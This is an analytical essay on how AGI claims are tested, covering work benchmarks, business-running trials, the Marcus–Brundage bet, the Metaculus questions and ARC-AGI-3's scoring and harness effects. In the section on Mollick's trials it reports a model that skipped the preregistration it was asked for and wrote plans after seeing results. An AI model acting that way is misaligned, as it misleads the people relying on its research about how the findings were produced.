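GPT-6 Astra does have published results on two other benchmarks of professional work. Agents' Last Exam, from a team at Berkeley led by Dawn Song, contains 1,490 tasks that more than 250 industry experts helped write. The tasks cover 55 subfields based on the US government's classification of occupations, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. The best system in that account, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 26.2% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, the average pass rate across all systems was 2.6%.

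OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may not be comparable with the best system's overall pass rate of 26.2% a few months earlier, which they roughly double. Clauday describes fields with scores under 30% as the weak ones, which is odd if the best overall pass rate was lower than that. Those field scores may include partial credit, and OpenAI's scores may too. OpenAI's table doesn't give separate scores for the hardest tier, where earlier systems nearly always failed, or a score for human professionals.

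AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. It tests whether a model can carry out business workflows across such applications. Three organisations have published scores for the same two models:

| Model | OpenAI | Zapier | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.4% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 28.8% | 60% |

Zapier's figures come from a post by its chief executive, Wade Foster, that eChai Ventures republished. Astra's lead over Sol is 23 percentage points in OpenAI's table, 13 in Zapier's and 9 in Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis uses a separate implementation that gives a model credit for the share of each task's objectives it completes, provided it breaks none of the rules. An employer would want to know how often the whole workflow is right, since one wrong field out of five in a customer record can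 still result in an invoice going to the wrong address. A pass mark of 50% on AutomationBench would be meaningless unless it specified the scoring rule, because Astra passes under one version and fails under another.

### What a job contains besides its deliverables

In GDPval, the RLI and similar benchmarks, a system receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one result. The account manager's job starts before the request for a quote and continues long after she sends it. She might learn in a phone call that a hospital is replacing its scanners, and find out what it needs before anyone asks for a quote. She may have to stop halfway through writing the quote because another client's delivery has gone missing. Two weeks later she notices that she used last year's prices and has to decide whether to tell the hospital. A year later she still has to answer for the delivery dates she promised.

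Finding the work corresponds to high agency in Hawkins's sense, because nobody has defined the problem. A benchmark removes this part of the job by supplying a prompt. Interruptions are easier to add to a test. A tester could change the client's requirements halfway through, introduce a more urgent task, and check whether the system returns to the original task and meets the new requirements.

A test that marks work on delivery also misses later corrections. Suppose a bookkeeper makes 20 errors a year and catches 18 before they do harm, while a system makes 10 and catches none. The system's work has half as many errors on delivery, but it leaves 10 errors in the accounts, while the bookkeeper leaves 2. To measure later corrections, the tester has to let the work continue long enough for errors to have consequences, and give the system a chance to notice them.

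Accountability is partly a legal matter. A company can discipline an employee and a court can hold her liable, but neither can do much to software. It would be unfair to count this against a system's competence. Accountability is also partly a skill, and a test can check whether the system keeps records that others can check, admits its mistakes and keeps commitments it made months earlier.

AI researchers also seem to distinguish doing every task from doing every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of human-level performance on all tasks by 2047, but on all occupations only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify if an occupation is just a set of tasks. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, so the survey is weak evidence about when machines will reach either level.

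### Asking an AI to run a business

Running a business includes all these parts of a job, and customers decide whether to pay. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. Current models are far more capable, so the loss is weak evidence of how they would do. But the model made these mistakes while dealing with customers, so a test that required only a pricing plan could easily have missed them.

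Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a similar challenge in November 2026 and described it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices.

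Mollick says the plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it. He stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would give customers poor value for their money. The result is therefore evidence about planning a business, not running one. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would make it a serious attempt, far more than the 20 minutes a month he had offered.

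Even a full trial would have given only one result. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%, so a single failure would have been unsurprising. Six failures in a row would be needed to reject a 40% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, and 14 to reject a 20% chance. Profit, which has also served as a contractual threshold for AGI, depends on luck, starting capital and the owner's reputation as well as competence. A fair test would give several human founders the same money, time and brief as the model.

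Mollick's other trials show that a good result can depend on a person's help in ways that aren't obvious. He asked the model for an original research paper in entrepreneurship. It found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, though nobody has fully checked these findings. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and rates it above what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked the model to preregister the study (file the hypotheses and methods publicly in advance), but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

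When he asked for a website that would teach a famously hard 1941 literature course enjoyably, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it did not detect them on its own. A manager could work well with such an assistant, but it would not suit an owner who planned to look in for 20 minutes a month.

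Mollick's verdict is "almost" AGI, under a definition that requires a system to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He also chose the tasks and judged the results himself, so his trials are better for finding kinds of weakness than for measuring how common each kind is.

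### A work task that the developer has not seen

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI test in a letter to readers, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The test falls between producing a single deliverable and running a business for a year. A judge designs a work experience that lasts several days, and the subject, either an AI system or a skilled person, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. A system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

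Ng mainly argues that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they know about. If the judge can choose any work and doesn't announce it beforehand, developers have nothing specific to prepare for. Unlike GDPval, the test also requires the subject to learn the job from a trainer, deal with live callers and adjust to criticism. This is close to Nilsson's idea of a system that people can teach.

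The pass condition is weaker than Ng's definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. One success as a call-centre operator shows competence at one job. Evidence of generality requires many experiences in different fields. If skilled people satisfy the judge 80% of the time, the tester needs about 200 experiences for the AI and 200 for the humans, with the same 10-point margin and error risks as in the test of reinventing human work. At three days each, the human experiences alone take 600 working days.

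Using only a few judges weakens the test further, because each has favourite kinds of task and their own idea of good work. If five judges design 40 experiences each, and differences between judges account for 10% of the variation in results, the 200 experiences carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. Having 40 judges design five each would give more information from the same number of experiences.

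An undisclosed test is also hard to repeat, because once a system has taken it, the developer may have the whole exchange on its servers and could train the next model on it. Judges can partly avoid this problem by giving the same new experience to several AI systems and several people in the same week, then publishing it with full records. Others could then check the verdicts, but the next round would need new material.

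Ng would welcome a competition that every AI system failed, because he thinks it would dampen hype about AGI. His preference for that result is a reason to have someone else set the standard and to keep the grading blind.

### What pass mark would support "most jobs"

An average over tasks can't show that a system does most jobs. A score of 75% on GDPval could come from a system that always wins in 33 of the 44 occupations and always loses in the other 11, or from one that wins three-quarters of the time in every occupation. Showing that a system does most jobs requires judging it on each job separately and then counting the jobs it passes.

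The tester could draw jobs at random from a full list of occupations and try the same system in each. To show with 95% confidence that it can do more than half of all jobs, the system has to pass in at least 20 out of 30, or 59 out of 100. A system that can do 70% of all jobs would pass the smaller test only 73% of the time, but would almost always pass the larger one.

How the tester randomly draws jobs also determines what "most" means. If every occupation has the same chance of selection, a pass supports a claim about most occupations. If the chance is proportional to the hours worked or total wages paid in each occupation, the same pass mark supports a claim about most working hours or most wages. The tester has to choose one of these methods before drawing the jobs.

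Each job then needs its own standard. One possible test is a three-month trial under a supervisor who also oversees people in that job. The system passes if its work is at least as good as the median employee's and it needs no more supervision. To "outperform" people, as the Charter puts it, the system would have to be clearly better. The trials can run at the same time to limit the delay, which a developer may object to because new models appear every few weeks.

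Grading errors can make a system appear able to do most jobs when it can do only a minority. The RLI's automated grader must have accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 projects that people rejected. If a tester wrongly passed a system on the same share of the jobs it couldn't do, a system that could do 45% of jobs would appear to do about 52%.

Existing samples of tasks are still far from random. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that a broad sample is feasible. They used more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so high marks would not show how much of the economy's work consists of such tasks.

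### Leaving out physical work

All of the recent tests exclude manual work, but Nilsson's list includes many manual jobs. Of his 22 sample jobs, eight are mainly manual, including dishwasher, farm worker and home health aide, and two more, security guard and tour guide, have to be done in person. That leaves at most 12 jobs for a system without a body, which would have to succeed in all of them, including retail salesperson, to do "most" of the sample.

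There is a reasonable case for excluding physical work. General intelligence in people doesn't depend on physical ability, and a paralysed person can be an excellent lawyer. A system might understand plumbing thoroughly and fail at it only because nobody has built a good enough robotic hand. Testing the system on a computer separates what it knows from what its machinery can do, and costs much less.

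Physical jobs require judgement that desk tests don't measure. The Foresight Institute points out that a housekeeper's job includes a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The machine has to work out where things are kept and what an unfamiliar appliance does, and recover from spills. A tester could examine part of this without a robot by letting the system direct a person who wears a camera and follows its instructions literally. If the pair repairs an engine that the person could not have repaired alone, the system has shown that it can diagnose a fault and plan the repair, but not that it can control a hand.

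The exclusion is justified if the claim is about computer-based work. The Charter's definition isn't limited to that work, so a developer that relies on it must count physical work when calculating "most", even if its system never attempts any.

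## Task checklists: the Marcus–Brundage bet and the Metaculus questions

A checklist sets out a few demanding tasks and how many of them a system must do, and a third party declares whether a system has done enough. This is cheaper than trying a system in a hundred jobs, which would also be slow and would still leave people arguing about what "most jobs" means. Two of the best-known checklists began as forecasting exercises. One is a bet between two researchers, and the other is a pair of questions on Metaculus, a website whose users predict when events will happen.

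### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks and records their agreement that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, giving $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Brundage's side of the bet suits someone who is at least 91% sure of winning. Early forecasts from only 54 people on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

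| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain its characters and plot | Ordinary adult |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, with no invented facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
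| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Expert |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Best humans |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Best humans |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Best humans |
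| Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check | Best humans |

Marcus and Brundage say that one might expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, while two need expert ability and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. The right-hand column applies that split in the order of their list. The split overrates ordinary adults, few of whom could write an obituary that the New York Times would print.

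The bet rules out "10 completely separate systems" but doesn't require a single system to do everything. Developers may adapt a system to a task, much as a screenwriter watches films before writing one, as long as they use modest resources. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks per task. They don't say whether two or three systems could divide the list, and they leave the judges to decide how general the successful systems are.

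Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges rule on what is technically feasible, so they can credit a task that no developer has attempted because nobody would pay for it. This keeps a lack of commercial interest from deciding the bet, but some of the eight successes could then rest on the judges' opinion of what a system could do, which is weaker evidence than watching it succeed.

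The pass marks for single tasks are mostly loose. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post noted that it doesn't say how repeatable a success must be, so one brief without an invented case might count even if the next ten contained several. The list asks for reliability on novels and programs but not on briefs or screenplays. Another commenter objected that 10,000 lines of code could be the core of an operating system or something far simpler.

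The most precise item is the last one, which Marcus and Brundage softened after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The system now has to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics, limited to proofs that build on results already, or nearly, in computer-checked libraries. It must get all 20 right. A system that converts 95% of such proofs correctly would fail this test about two times in three, though the judges have the final say.

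### Where the bet stands

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) suggested in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it be tried on the ten tasks. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Diario TI reports that Marcus replied by estimating that Astra might meet one or two of the ten. That is far short of eight, but Marcus is a party to the bet and its judges have not made that ruling. *2025 in AI predictions* records his earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025.

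Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus and other independent critics of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks seem closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The list has not changed, since Marcus and Brundage published it 20 months before Astra's release. Forrester's stronger point is that Marcus also helped develop a separate definition of AGI. A critic with two standards can apply the stricter one after seeing the results, just as a developer can choose a convenient pass mark.

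### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020) set the easier of the two Metaculus questions in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one asks about the "first general AI system". Each question requires a single system to meet four conditions. The table draws on a summary of both questions in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* and on the wording of the harder one in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

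| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person can easily do all four | At least some humans can do each |
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% across all subjects in a set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
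| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark |
| Game or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

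A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. In the adversarial Turing test, judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human and expose the machine. One successful demonstration meets this condition if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The model car task also requires only one.

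The single-system rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs. A system might satisfy it on the easier question by explaining its reasoning on an SAT problem or describing its progress while playing the game. The rule is harder to apply to the model-car task, because if a language model reads the instructions and a separate program moves the robot's fingers, the judges would have to decide whether the two count as one system.

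The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which can be resolved in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, a system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them, or the question's author and two AI experts he picks can decide by majority vote. The developers' statement is the weakest evidence of the three, because they have an interest in the answer and don't have to run the tests.

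### Where the forecasts stand

Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus that day was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second. The Decoder gives the three earliest forecasts in this table:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
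|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years closer within about a year, but January 2026 passed without the question resolving. Progress may have been slower than forecasters expected, or too few people may have been willing to run the tests. The published date combines a prediction of when a system will be able to meet the conditions with a prediction of when someone will show that it does.

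The range Metaculus gave around the 2027 median began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. Some forecasts may have been out of date, but forecasters may also have suspected that an existing system already qualified. An earlier date is possible on at least the harder question, because the official date is when the public first learned of the system's capabilities, even if the judges decide later.

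### Conditions that have aged

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to meet all four conditions. AGI Society also relies on results from other models when it compares Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, citing earlier GPT models as evidence on Turing's imitation game. New models usually keep the abilities of old ones, but a tester should check this, since Astra was rated lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on office work.

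The Turing test condition is also open to dispute. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, no longer takes place, so nobody can settle the matter by winning it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators have noted that judges in past contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. GPT-4.5's interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas a strict reading of the condition would require judges who tried hard to expose it as a machine.

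Other conditions have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between systems. Leading models scored above 90% on the Hendrycks questions in 2024. Those questions and the Winograd schemas have been public for years, so the answers may have leaked into training data. Some versions of the SAT condition allow training on other mathematics problems only if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams. A developer that trains on much of the public web would struggle to show that it had complied.

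The Hendrycks condition has also become more lenient. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, but the 2026 wording keeps only the average. The set covers 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question. A system could therefore guess blindly in seven subjects, get everything right in the other 50 and still average just under 91%. It would fail under the older rule because it would score only about 25% in the seven subjects where it guessed.

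Once models meet the easy conditions, the outcome depends on those that nobody has much reason to test. A developer gains little commercially from showing that its language model can finish a 1980s video game or assemble a toy Ferrari. Marcus and Brundage avoided part of this problem by leaving out physical tasks, so that advances in robot hardware would not decide their bet.

Meeting all four conditions might also be weaker evidence of AGI than it seems. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* argues that a developer could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would do all three and could explain its answers, so it would satisfy the single-system rule. But the fine-tuning would probably not help with unrelated work, and might make the model worse at it. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus'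 strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on a similar false acceptance for the harder question, but there were only seven of them.

Keeping the exact task secret, as Ng proposes for work experiences, makes this kind of preparation harder. "Almost any new video game", in the Marcus–Brundage list, is a better condition than Montezuma's Revenge because the judges can pick a game released that week, which no developer has trained on. The condition also remains useful as particular games become familiar.

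### All of four or eight of ten

If a system must pass every item, one untested condition blocks the verdict. A rule of eight out of ten allows two untested conditions. The next table compares the two rules for systems with the same chance of success at every item. The last column assumes that the ten tasks come in five pairs, and that a system either passes both tasks in a pair or fails both.

| Chance of success at each item | Passes all of four | Passes eight of ten, independent tasks | Passes eight of ten, paired tasks |
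|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| 70% | 24% | 38% | 53% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% | 92% |

If the tasks are independent, the weak system is about equally likely to pass under either rule, but the strong system is much more likely to pass under the eight-of-ten rule. If the judges can't test one task and count it as a failure, the strong system still passes 77% of the time under that rule, but it can't pass under the all-of-four rule.

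The advantage depends on how closely the tasks are related. Following a film or a novel requires tracking the characters and what they know. Books and screenplays both need a sustained story, obituaries and legal briefs both need accurate sources, and programs and formal proofs both need exact notation. A system that can do one task in such a pair can probably do the other, so the second adds little information. If the tasks formed five pairs and a system always passed both tasks in a pair or neither, the weak system would pass the test more than three times as often as it would with independent tasks.

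Success can be correlated across the whole list as well as within pairs. If the average correlation between any two tasks is 0.3, the ten tasks are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, by the formula used for repeated runs of the same task: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3). Nobody has measured the real correlation. A tester could estimate it by giving the ten tasks to many different systems, and then replace tasks that systems nearly always pass or fail together.

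Two systems can also pass with different abilities. If one fails the first two tasks and another fails the last two, both score eight but share only six successes. There are 45 ways to fail exactly two of the ten tasks, and they can reflect different weaknesses. A system that can't process images or video could fail the film and video game tasks and still pass on the other eight, which mainly involve text. That pass would mislead an employer who needed the system to use ordinary office software.

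A checklist can prevent this by requiring both a minimum total and a minimum in each area. For example, a system might have to pass eight of the ten tasks, including at least one that depends on vision and one that involves learning something new. This rule still works if one task becomes obsolete, as long as each area has more than one task. The certifier should also publish which tasks the system failed, because the total doesn't show this.

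### Tasks that most people cannot do

Several readers objected to Marcus and Brundage's list because hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. The split by difficulty strengthens this objection. A system that completes all six tasks expected of ordinary adults and experts still fails, because passing requires eight of the ten. It needs two more from the group that stretches the best humans, and at least one of those must be a book, a screenplay or a discovery good enough for a major prize, since the only other task in the group is converting proofs. A person who could do eight of the ten would be extraordinary, even with years to prepare.

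The reply is that a high pass mark makes it less likely that a system without general intelligence will pass. A clever trick is unlikely to produce an Oscar-calibre screenplay, a bug-free program and a sound legal brief. If one system did eight of these tasks, few people would doubt that it was general.

Most of that protection comes from the variety of the tasks, because difficulty alone doesn't guarantee breadth. One reader pointed to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but the program can't write a letter. Requiring Nobel-calibre work would therefore exclude nearly every human scientist but could still admit some narrow programs. The restriction on separate systems does more to exclude such programs.

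Prize-level tasks are also hard to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up, while the judges of the bet may have only months. Books and screenplays are easier to judge because they can be compared blind. A reader suggested mixing an AI text with award-winning works that the judges have never read and asking them to pick out the AI's. If they can't, the AI text is probably as good as the others, although the tester would need to know how many drafts the developer discarded before choosing the one they submitted.

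The high bar makes a pass more convincing but a failure less informative. Marcus and Brundage reasonably claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Others have used the list to argue that AGI has not arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write, and quotes the economist Basil Halperin's conclusion that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by that standard. The conclusion may be right, but an AI's failure to write such a screenplay doesn't show it, because nearly all well-educated adults would fail too.

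Halperin's own trial is better evidence. GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Most adults who use a computer could do this job unaided, so the need for supervision counts against human-level competence in a way that a mediocre screenplay doesn't. A fairer test of human level would give 30 varied chores like this to both the model and a group of ordinary people. It would also be cheap enough to repeat with new chores whenever a developer releases a model.

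## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

One task on the Marcus–Brundage list is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a benchmark made up entirely of such games. Its designers invented the games for the test, so people and AI systems should be meeting them for the first time. This is the opposite of the approach Hawkins recommends, because no employer would pay for this kind of work. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September came with a claim that the age of AGI had begun, and a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 became the best-known evidence for it.

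### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, the skills a system already has are weak evidence of its intelligence, because its developers may have trained it at length on each one. Similarly, someone who plays the piano well after one year of lessons learned more efficiently than someone who took ten years to play equally well. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

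"Any skill" covers an unlimited range of tasks, but the benchmark includes only short puzzle games. "Efficiently" could refer to the time, computation, data or risk involved. The foundation counts only the moves a player makes in the game.

### How an environment works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, which the foundation calls environments, with at least six levels each. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

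Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The instructions to an AI model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise cover only how to reply. In an invented example, a player finds that one key pushes a block, that a block on a certain cell opens a gap in a wall, and that pushing a second block through the gap ends the level. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

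The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

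Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 more for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and another 55 for its annual competition (the fully private set). The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments is true of groups of people but not of a typical person. The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each environment, once each, usually for no more than 20 minutes. It kept an environment if at least two of them finished every level.

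ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says humans reliably score above 90%, but this can't be true of the average tester, since most attempts ended before the last level.

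The human baseline represents a typical successful player, which is a stricter standard than the typical adult that many claims about AGI refer to. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of moves and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts. If four out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result of those four, and a system that matches it has done better than most of the ten.

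### How moves become a score

If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the system takes a moves, its score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, because the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves is squared. Squaring penalises trial and error heavily. The foundation stops a run that reaches five times the baseline, when the score for the level would be only 4%.

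Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is:

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

Uncompleted levels score zero. Because of the first term, a system that completes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. The level formula above follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, so a level could earn up to 1.32.

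The score depends on the number of moves as well as the levels completed, so 62.7% isn't the share of games solved. A system could get that score by finishing every game with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. A system can also score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. In a six-level game, it could use twice as many moves as the baseline on the third level and still get 100% by using at least 7% fewer on the other five.

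### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player's result to the median player's and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%. It explained that under the old rule, one player's lucky early choice could set an unfairly strict baseline. The revised technical paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the top scorer at release, with 0.50%.

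Scores then rose quickly. This table gives the official results, with the first figure reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
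| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The figures in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On the Provider Adapter, the three models with scores are within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so that version of the test now barely separates them. The Standard harness still does, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it.

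*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on launch day, reports both of Astra's scores. ARC Prize observed Astra turning an unfamiliar game into logical rules and inventing shorthand to keep track of the position. Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. If that figure covers all levels, it must refer to the Provider Adapter, because a system that did so well on the Standard harness would have scored above 90%.

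Astra used fewer moves than people but cost more per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its testers around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is less than $20 per game. A measure of efficiency that included cost could therefore have ranked people above Astra.

### What each harness keeps

The Standard harness carries the model's reply from one move to the next, so the model can leave itself notes. It does not keep the private reasoning that led to the reply. OpenAI said in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

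The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves, in a form that only the provider can read. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which means replacing older material with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
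|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. More effort greatly improved scores on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the adapter. OpenAI's explanation for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would account for the difference. A model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again at every move, while one that keeps it can continue its plan. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens on the adapter.

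### Which score is fair

OpenAI argues that its models use retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, and are trained with both. Turning both on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. People also remember what they were just thinking, which strengthens OpenAI's case when models are compared with humans.

ARC Prize argues that every model should face the same conditions, and that an AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. In its early tests, a harness of this kind, which Duke University researchers had developed on a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. The high score depended on a strategy that people had supplied, and the gain did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

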